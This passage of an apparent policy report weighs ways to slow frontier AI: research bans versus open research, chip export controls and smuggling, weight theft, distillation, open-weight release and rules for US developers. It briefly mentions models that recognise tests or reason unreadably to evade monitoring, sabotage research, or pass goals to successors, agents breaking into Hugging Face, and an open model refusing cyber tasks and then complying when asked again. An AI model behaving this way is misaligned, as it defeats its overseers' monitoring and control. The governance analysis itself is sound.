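| Full-time auditors at a company | Unexplained projects and use of staff | Work done elsewhere | Outsiders see commercial secrets |
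| Monitoring software on work devices | Restricted work by employees | Work on personal devices | Loss of privacy at work |
| Scanning of requests to AI systems | AI systems doing forbidden research | Disguised requests and unmonitored chips | Software reads users' requests |
| Search warrants and surprise inspections | Notes, code and records of experiments | Places nobody suspects | Searches of homes, offices and computers |
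| Tests of AI models | Unexplained gains in ability | Secret models, and models that recognise a test | Developers must give outsiders early access |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects, and automated checks to work best for declared companies. He is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify. The existing evidence suggests that a ban could stop law-abiding companies from openly competing on methods, which is where most of today's research effort goes, but would give much weaker assurance that a determined state was complying.

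### Publishing the research instead

The AI Futures Project calls its alternative total research transparency. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo listed it as the plan's second principle, after buying time. Under it, anyone could see nearly everything that researchers at the leading companies see, including code, experiments and training runs. Outsiders could also buy computing time in the same research data centres to run their own experiments. If the United States and China disliked something they saw, they could agree to ban it.

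Model weights would stay closed, even to the researchers. Plan A would limit the data leaving research data centres to about one megabyte a second and would keep a public copy of whatever left. The limit is a weak barrier by itself, because a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes and could leave in a little over two days at that speed. The plan therefore depends on someone noticing any weights hidden in the outgoing data.

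The main argument for publication is that it removes much of the reason to race. Companies look for better methods largely to gain an advantage over their rivals, and that advantage disappears if every rival sees a new method at once. Today's reasoning models, for example, write out their thoughts in text that people can check. A company might gain by developing a model that reasons in a form nobody can read, and it might do so mainly for fear that a competitor will do it first. If all research were open, each company would know that nobody else was trying.

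This argument is plausible but incomplete. A company with more chips than its rivals could still benefit from a published method by using it on a larger scale. Publication also spreads ideas and saves researchers from repeating failed work. The transformer appeared in a public paper, and Google's competitors built their businesses on it. If dozens of companies share their methods, each may try less hard while the field moves just as fast. Plan A therefore also has governments limit how fast methods improve and steer companies towards progress that comes from extra compute.

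A stronger advantage of openness is that it makes rules easier to write and enforce. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR, where Cotra works, assessed the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. METR had to justify each question in advance and could not simply ask companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could censor what METR published. All four participating companies said that their models did not reason in an unreadable form, but outsiders had no direct way to check.

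With full access, researchers could investigate unexpected problems, and competitors with the right expertise could report violations. Rules could be less precise, because the public would see if a company followed a rule's wording but not its purpose. Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside audits.

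Openness could also discourage some safety research, because a company that has to publish every result may avoid experiments that would make its model look dangerous. And publishing evidence doesn't make anyone act on it. A regulator who depends on the companies for advice, or a government that wants to win the AI race, can still explain away a public warning.

### Does openness help secret projects?

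The most serious objection to total transparency is that it gives new methods to anyone running a secret project. Even if a government withdraws companies' permission to use a method, a secret project that has learned it can keep using it.

Plan A's defenders reply that secrecy would fail anyway. RAND, an American research organisation, explains that insights about algorithms are harder to protect than model weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights also exist in documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can leak one in a conversation. RAND still thinks companies can protect such insights to some extent.

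The options differ partly in degree. The AI 2040 team makes very rough guesses about how much progress in methods would leak under three arrangements, and says it has no special expertise in security.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share of progress in methods that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site; the public gets edited reports | About 47% |
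| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | About 14% |

The figure for public research is below 100 per cent because some progress consists of huge datasets or software closely matched to particular hardware, which others can't easily copy. On these guesses, full publication leaks about 20 percentage points more than ordinary guarded research. Preventing most of the leaks would require confining researchers to the site, which few of them would accept.

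The other reply is that a secret project would be short of chips. In the AI 2040 scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, against roughly 100 million used for AI research in the open. The published methods would help the project, but it would have only about 1/200 as much compute to run them on.

That reply is much stronger for Plan A than for MIRI's plan, because under MIRI's halt the frontier would stay still and any published improvement would bring the secret laboratory closer to it. Half a million chips would also be far more than a project needs if somebody discovered a way to build dangerous AI with far less compute. Plan A has to prevent that discovery, because its openness would spread the method everywhere.

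### One technique under both rules

Suppose researchers find a technique that cuts the cost of training by two-thirds and also makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Safety researchers would want to use it, and so would a laboratory with too few chips.

Under MIRI's draft, the international body would have to decide whether the technique's threefold saving makes AI "dramatically" cheaper to develop. The safety benefit alone would not exempt it. The most cautious decision would be to prohibit the technique, since the saving is about a year of recent progress and nobody can undo it. The body could instead treat the technique as controlled research and let a few monitored laboratories study whether it makes models safer.

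If the body approved the technique for general use, it could compensate by lowering the limit on training runs from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. It would also have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 H100-equivalents to about five, which would require a new search for small clusters.

The researchers might not have expected the saving. Scher suggests that they register their plans in advance, but acknowledges that it is hard to predict what research will lead to. Someone trying only to make models easier to monitor could accidentally discover a more efficient training method and then hesitate to report it. A workable ban would need to protect people who report such discoveries.

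Under Plan A, the technique would become public while researchers were still testing it. Rivals could try to reproduce the result, and critics could check whether the model's readable reasoning determined its answers. If the benefit was real, governments could allow the technique and slow the growth of training compute to keep progress at the agreed rate.

If a method that saves compute and includes monitoring were published, secret projects would get it too. Everyone's methods would improve by the same factor, so a secret laboratory would be no closer to the public frontier, but it would need only a third as much compute to reach any fixed level of danger. It might also find a way to remove the monitoring and still save the compute.

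In this case, MIRI's design is more likely to lose a useful safety technique, while Plan A's is more likely to release a dangerous one before anyone has assessed it. Filtered transparency is a compromise in which American and Chinese auditors examine the technique inside a secure site and decide whether to release it. But a small group would then make the decision, and outsiders could not easily check its reasoning.

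### Earlier attempts to restrict research

Nuclear secrecy is the most extensive precedent for restricting research. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing work on nuclear fission, but a French group refused. By 1940 American physicists were withholding their papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western papers on fission had stopped appearing, inferred that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, and warned Stalin.

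After the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Act made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret by default, a rule often called "born secret". The secrecy has lasted about eighty years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from spies. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb using only public information, and they produced a credible design.

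To build a bomb, countries needed enriched uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge. AI developers similarly need chips, but better methods reduce the number of chips needed much more than a clever bomb design reduces the need for nuclear material. Nuclear secrecy was also meant to keep American knowledge from others while American weapons research continued, so it is weak evidence of whether governments can stop a line of research everywhere.

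The recombinant-DNA moratorium is closer to a real halt. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The group worried, for instance, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

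The moratorium shows that scientists will sometimes stop voluntarily, but it lasted only about seven months and covered a few experiments. Most of the experts belonged to a small academic community and the biotechnology industry barely existed, whereas AI researchers work for companies with large revenues. Scientists could also test the risks in secure laboratories, while MIRI fears a danger from AI that nobody could safely test at full scale. Biopreparat was starting its secret work at about the time Western biologists were pausing their experiments.

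The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government block publication of a patent application that affects national security, but it reaches only people who apply for patents. The government's failure to contain RSA encryption in the 1970s is probably a better guide to what happens when a powerful idea fits in a short paper and researchers have already shared it.

### The objection from scientific freedom

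Many scientists would object to a research ban even if it worked. Research on AI methods is largely mathematics and programming, which people can do almost anywhere, so preventing it would mean restricting what they study, teach and say to one another. It would be hard to define which research is banned, because many people who study how models work also learn how to improve them. Cautious universities might avoid even permitted topics for fear of investigation, and governments could use the same powers against political opponents.

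Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a compute limit alone won't prevent superintelligence and that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. They also argue that the current AI race is the greater threat to freedom, since it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They would limit abuse by keeping the ban narrow, sharing control among countries, and making its operation more transparent.

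This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks research should never face limits. It is less convincing about the draft's particular limits, which would cover teaching as well as experiments and could change after adoption. People would have stronger protection if the agreement required independent court approval for searches, gave researchers a right of appeal, and made new categories of forbidden research expire unless governments renewed them.

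Total transparency interferes less with what scientists may study, but it reduces their privacy. Plan A would publicly record what researchers did on the research computers. Academics might welcome this more than company employees would, but few people do their best thinking when anyone can watch.

### Levers short of a ban

Governments could begin by no longer funding research whose main purpose is to make general-purpose AI more capable, and funding work on safety and applications instead. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA also relied on government funding at first, because they bound only researchers who took federal money. Changes in government funding would have less effect on AI companies, which mostly use private money.

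In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that governments define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, and want governments to prepare to slow it without committing to do so yet.

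Another option, the "Plan A*" variant, is to keep chips scarce but leave research unrestricted, so that nobody would have to judge which ideas were dangerous. According to *Plan A*, a follow-up post that suggests further work, limiting progress mainly through compute would be easier to enforce than the published plan.

Publication norms could slow the spread of methods without criminal penalties. Conferences and journals could ask reviewers to consider whether a paper would make dangerous AI much cheaper to develop, and authors could give sensitive results to a safety institute before releasing them. Such norms would have little effect on companies that already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, but they would do more to keep academic work from reaching hidden projects.

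Governments could also offer experts other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so they would be less tempted to sell their skills abroad. A similar programme for 30,000 AI researchers, at an assumed $500,000 each, would cost $15 billion a year. It would give people who lost their jobs under a research ban a legal way to use their skills, and keep them in contact with colleagues who might notice if they disappeared into a secret project.

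## Keeping chips and models from actors outside the rules

A government or company that never accepted the limits can catch up if it gets enough chips, or a copy of a model someone else has trained. The United States has tried since October 2022 to keep the best AI chips out of China, and its experience provides some evidence of how well chip controls work. Governments have done much less to keep trained models from spreading.

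### What the chip controls cover

American policy changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Change by the US government | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Lifts the H20 restriction | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extends trade blacklists to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company | Tighter |
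| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Considers licences for the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, and adds five countries to the licence list | Tighter |

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions on H200 sales to China. An exporter may send China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers. It must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. The conditions do not limit the size of the models a buyer may train, because the rule is meant to keep the United States ahead rather than to slow AI.

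The cap is generous. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* (2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow about 1 million to go to China. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. But the Chinese government may not want them. In January, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported White House adviser David Sacks's claim that China was rejecting the chip.

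The November rule deals with rented chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the government presumes its chip supplier knows that the rule requires a licence (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

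The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the rule's threshold to about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent use, those chips would take 53 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size assumed earlier for today's leading run, but less than six weeks to complete one of 10^24 FLOP, the size MIRI would ban. The threshold therefore makes sense for protecting an American lead at the frontier, but is far too high to enforce MIRI's limit.

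The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and it supported a bill to change the law, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips rented abroad.

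Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that authorities and journalists detect between 10 and 80 per cent of the total. It made a separate estimate from the number of black-market sellers in China and the volume each might handle. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

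Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the known volume. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. In the other case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts had not yet tested most of the allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

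Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's range. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The overlap is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the later ones borrow from CNAS's model.

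If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were all in one data centre, they could complete a training run at today's frontier in about three weeks. The chips missing from Megaspeed's sites would take about four months to do the same. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners, but even the low end of Epoch AI's range is seven times the roughly 40,000 needed to finish such a run within a year.

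Enforcement has been slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and two years later cabinet members were still arguing over why it had taken so long to restrict sales to the company, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for smuggling semiconductor technology to China in the year to May 2026. Most of that came from one case against Applied Materials, which had shipped $126 million of chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary.

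### How far China's own production has come

Smuggled chipmaking equipment may matter more in the long run than smuggled chips, because a factory can use it to produce chips for years. China's main contract chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It makes advanced chips with older machines, which takes more steps and produces more defective chips. Foreign controls on high-bandwidth memory are another obstacle.

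Estimates of how many AI chips China makes are poor. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year, but a government defending its controls has some reason to prefer a low number. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts China's capacity for 2026 at about 450,000 H200-equivalents, but it is a post on a data-centre contractor's blog and therefore weak evidence. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and domestic production combined, but they do not show how many were made in China.

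Even by the higher figures, China is far behind in total supply. If smuggled chips are a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's, China has about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute on its territory. But Chinese chipmakers don't need American permission to sell in China, so their share of the Chinese market matters as much as their current volume. The Chinese government restricted H20 imports after the United States allowed them again, which suggests it would accept a temporary shortage to help its own chipmakers.

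### Delay or prevention

The chip controls have not kept Chinese developers from building very capable models. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. If Chinese companies would have been level with American ones without the controls, the controls have delayed them by about eight months. The delay caused by the controls may be shorter, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start. It would be longer if Chinese companies would otherwise have taken the lead.

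The gap is small partly because Chinese developers have improved their models without training runs on the American scale. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, scored 133 on it, and V3.2, released a year later, scored 146. Estimated training compute rose only from 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of the gain came from letting V3.2 reason at length before answering, which shifts computation from training to use.

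In the same data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Six months earlier, xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147 with perhaps 86 times as much compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. Still, a shortage of chips seems unlikely to stop a developer from reaching a level that others have already reached.

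These comparisons may understate what the controls achieve. Companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, so Chinese companies could be close behind in their best model but much further behind in how much research or paid work they can do with it. It is also unclear which chips they used. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If he is right, their success is weaker evidence of what a company can do under an effective ban.

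Governments should watch how the gap between American and Chinese models changes over time to tell whether the controls prevent Chinese progress beyond some level or only delay it. If they only delay it, Chinese models will keep reaching each American level some months later. If they prevent it, the gap will grow by about a month every month once American models pass that level. So far it has not grown this way. The November restrictions on rented chips are tighter and so provide a better test. If they work, the gap should begin to widen as developers finish the models they had already started.

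The other useful evidence would come from an American advance that Chinese developers could not copy because nobody had published the method or sold access to the model. If they still matched it in about the usual time, they could probably keep advancing without a leader to follow. Whether they could do so is the most important question for a halt, but existing data provide little evidence on it because Chinese companies have always had stronger models to learn from.

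### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets even the abilities that the developer has kept from the public. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $1.9 billion at 40 per cent chip utilization and the $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed, but the resulting weights would fit on a portable disk.

Someone who steals a model doesn't get the training data or the staff who could build the next version, and still needs chips to run the model. The need for chips is a weak barrier. If one copy needs 30 chips, the smuggled hardware in Epoch AI's central estimate could run 22,000 copies at once. A stolen model normally becomes outdated within a year or so, but during a halt it would stay at the frontier, so thieves would have more reason to try.

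RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways to attack a company's model weights and defined five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. RAND thought no company could reach that level at the time, and that reaching it would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

Companies have improved their security since then, but there is little public evidence that any has reached that level. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most capable model, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It didn't claim that these would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

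Long periods of restraint require very good security. Suppose three companies each have a 5 per cent chance a year of losing their best model. The chance that at least one of them loses it within ten years is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79 per cent. Cutting each company's yearly risk to 0.5 per cent reduces the ten-year chance to 14 per cent.

The main drawback of protecting models is that it slows work. Fewer employees can access the weights, research computers lose their internet connections, and routine changes need a second person's approval. A company in a race has strong reasons to resist these measures, but it would lose less by accepting them under a slowdown that also binds its competitors.

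### Distillation

DeepSeek showed how much a model can learn from a stronger one's answers when it published its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One with 32 billion weights solved 73 per cent of the problems from a hard mathematics contest, compared with 80 per cent for R1. The same small model solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers.

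The 800,000 answers would cost only $80,000, assuming each is 10,000 tokens long and the price is $10 per million tokens. But the student model must already be fairly capable, so someone still has to pay for its original training. The student also learns mainly what the questions bring out, so a distiller who asks about mathematics and programming will get little of the teacher's skill in biology.

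Developers can hide their models' written reasoning, check customers' identities and look for suspicious patterns of use. These measures are hard to enforce against a determined customer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers and outside safety researchers from using it to check a model's answers.

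The only reliable way to stop imitators from copying a model is not to sell access to it. But if a company kept its best model for internal use, the public would know much less about what the company had built.

### Open release

Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months it found in October 2025.

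The four-month figure comes from a method that favors open models. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score. The average gap in capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

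Open models also tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers tune them to the public tests. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber ability as of October 2026.

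A slowdown limited to the leading companies would let open models catch up. If open models trail the leading companies' models by L months, and those companies continue at a fraction s of their former pace while open developers carry on as before, open models draw level after L / (1 − s) months.

| Pace of the leading companies | Time to draw level from a 4-month lag | From an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
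| Full stop | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half | 8 months | 16 months |
| Three-quarters | 16 months | 32 months |

These times are probably too short, because open developers would have fewer new methods and answers to copy as they approached the frontier. Even so, a slowdown that leaves out open developers would hold back the most capable models for perhaps a year or two, and it would shorten the period in which people defending computer systems have better tools than attackers. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available to everyone.

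Defenders already have little time. In an October 2026 test by Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models released no more than a year earlier.

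Supporters of open release think it makes people safer overall. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a criminal group, which can change its methods in a week.

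Open weights have other benefits. Users can keep their data private and don't depend on a supplier that may change or withdraw the model. Researchers can study the weights directly, including for some safety research. Openness also keeps a few companies or governments from controlling all capable AI. Such control is a serious concern if restraint might last for decades.

Papadatos's side has the better argument about any model that could cause a catastrophe, because the developer can't recall the model or correct a mistake once the weights are public. AISI easily got past the safeguards when it tested recent open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few cyber tasks but complied when asked again. The case for openness is much stronger for less dangerous models, which are still the large majority. A sensible rule would require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing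 its weights, and would leave models below a stated level of danger alone.

That rule would have little effect unless it bound Chinese companies, which make many of the best open models. Chip controls may have encouraged them to publish their models. According to DW, Chinese companies responded to the American restrictions by prioritising open models built on "good enough" technology. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones. American officials have discussed restricting Chinese open models, but a ban in one country wouldn't stop people elsewhere from using the copies they already have.

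### Denying a rival and asking for its consent

Rules on open models, like any lasting limit on training, need China's agreement, and export controls make that harder to get. When the United States extended its blacklists to subsidiaries in September 2025, China's commerce ministry called the move "extremely malicious" (Liu, 2025, *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*). A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American proposal for a joint halt was another attempt to keep China behind.

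Governments can also trade controls away. The United States suspended the subsidiary rule after six weeks, and China in return suspended restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). In November 2026 President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with China. Controls that depend on trade talks are a poor basis for a restraint meant to last ten years.

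On the other hand, the controls let the United States offer to sell China chips in exchange for inspections of the data centres that house them, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power to states that renounced nuclear weapons. Legal sales would also be easier to monitor than smuggling, because inspectors would know where a registered H200 had gone but would have to search for most of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate. But each chip sold would add to the computing power China could use if it later left the deal, so the United States would have to decide how much of that risk to accept in return for inspections.

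## Binding the companies within one country

A government can restrain the companies on its own territory without a rival's consent. It can send auditors into their offices, fine them and protect employees who report violations, so it can enforce rules that inspectors could hardly check in a hostile state. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, could therefore do a lot to control the pace of AI development. By December 2026 it had done little, and nearly every training delay at an American company was the company's own decision.

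### Four rules for developers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had just published Plan A, proposed four rules for American developers. It worked them out in about a week and calls them tentative. The government would begin with the simplest rule and move towards ones that work better but take more preparation. All four work best if auditors have extensive access inside the companies.

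The quickest rule to impose is the stopgap pause described earlier, in which all compute serves outside customers. It is easy to check because any training is a violation. But a company that saw the pause coming could generate and store training data beforehand, and its engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

To let training resume, the government could instead set minimum shares for each company's use of compute. In the project's example, at least 70 per cent serves outside customers and at least 25 per cent goes to safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable, including training, experiments and running the AI systems that help with research. Some insights from safety research also make models more capable, and the project assumes that they contribute as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. The effect is the same as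 if 90 per cent went to customers and 10 per cent to capability work.

Limiting development to a fixed share of a company's compute slows the company mainly at the start. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that leading companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve customers. Going from half of all compute to an effective 10 per cent would cut development compute fivefold. But suppose the company's total compute grew fivefold a year, the round rate used earlier for leading training runs. Its development compute would then return to the old level after one year and keep growing as fast as before. To go on slowing the company, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share. AI Futures Project also expects most of the extra time to come while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of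 the safety research.

Companies could get round the shares by having a friendly customer generate training data for them, or by training on their customers' conversations, so the project would ban both. It would also have companies publish their safety research, because a regulator would struggle to tell safety work from capability work. A company that misused its safety compute would then pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies would keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, making the experiments less relevant. The project would therefore start with a 5 per cent safety share, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

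The third proposal restricts which models companies may use to help with AI research, and does not limit compute. A model would be allowed only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. Auditors would look at what the models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

This age rule has little effect while AI contributes little to research, but its effect grows as progress speeds up. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, time horizons grow 7.6-fold in a year, so a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest model can. If progress were three times as fast, those tasks would be about a hundredth as long. Sceptics who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept the rule, because it would have little effect if they are right. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its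 successor.

The weak point is the date when training ends, which a commenter on AI Futures Project's post said is hard to determine. A company could declare a model finished and keep changing it through supposedly minor updates. But if every update restarted the nine months, companies would hesitate to fix faults in the models they were using.

Once the government is ready for it, the project's preferred rule is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's plans for the coming period lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. A company could lower its score by choosing a safer but less efficient method, whereas under a fixed compute share that choice would gain it nothing. The ceiling would slow development most when the assessors saw the most danger,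 which would probably be late in development. It could also make a company withdraw a misbehaving model instead of just working more slowly.

In the project's example, the step from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything takes 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of takeover. With the ceiling, the risk might fall to around 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. For three companies, the project translates this into a limit of roughly 1 per cent a month. If that limit applies to each company and the risks are independent, the total reaches 40 per cent after 17 months. But a slowdown is supposed to lengthen the step, and over 30 months the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60 per cent. To keep the total at 40 per cent, the government would have to set the limit near 0.6 per cent a month. By comparison, the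 American aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Nobody has a tested method for making such estimates. Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, and a government could use a subjective score to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are cruder, but they apply equally to everyone and make corruption easier to prove.

| Rule | What auditors check | How a company could game it | When it slows most |
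|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | That no training takes place | Store up training data beforehand | At once |
| Minimum compute shares | Use of compute and publication of safety research | Obtain training data through customers | Early |
| Research only with models at least nine months old | What models do for researchers | Declare training finished, then keep updating | When AI speeds up research |
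| Ceiling on assessed risk | The danger in a company's plans | Put pressure on the assessors | When assessors see most danger |

### The effect on China's progress

AI Futures Project argues that domestic rules in the United States would slow China too, in response to the usual objection that they would give China the lead. Chinese developers learn from the answers of American models, use methods that American researchers discovered, and could steal American weights. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy. The project estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing, twice as long as Scher and colleagues expected.

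The argument is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the size is uncertain because Chinese companies have never had to work without a stronger model to learn from. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping this kind of copying could add about seven months to the lead, though American companies have an interest in a high number.

Security could matter more than either estimate. If American companies reached superhuman AI before they could protect it, China might steal it soon afterwards. The project thinks that if companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States might even be further ahead when it reached superhuman AI.

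Still, by the project's own estimate, domestic rules would provide at most about a year of extra time. After that, the United States would have to speed up again or give up its lead, unless China had adopted similar rules.

### Legal authority

AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. A commenter on the project's post disputed this on legal grounds. No federal statute mentions compute shares or caps on training. The president could try to use emergency economic powers, but the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that these do not cover peacetime tariffs, and it was wary of new uses for old statutes. The Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more, and using it to make data centres do less would also be a new use.

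The same commenter estimated that a new law and the regulations under it would take four to six years. Work started in 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2032, while the project's members give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that can replace all human software engineers. Others replied that Congress can move much faster in an emergency, as it did when it authorised military force within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A bill drafted in advance would help in either case.

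Auditors also need a legal right of access. METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but the company can withdraw it, and would have the most reason to do so when an audit threatened a training run. Bank examiners have a legal right of access and can arrive unannounced.

### Preparing first and acting past a threshold

The project's post responded to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026. The letter called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed it.

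In a report for IFP, Fist and colleagues found the letter's reasoning partly convincing. AI is taking over more research tasks, and a simple forecast by METR has it doing over 99 per cent of them by 2032. It is less clear whether this will make AI improve faster, since Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues would therefore prepare now, but move resources away from the riskiest research only past a threshold. Even then, AI might advance much faster than it does today, and moving the resources would have slowed it only compared with an even faster advance.

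The institute judges any measure taken before then by five criteria:

- It covers only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research proves unlikely.
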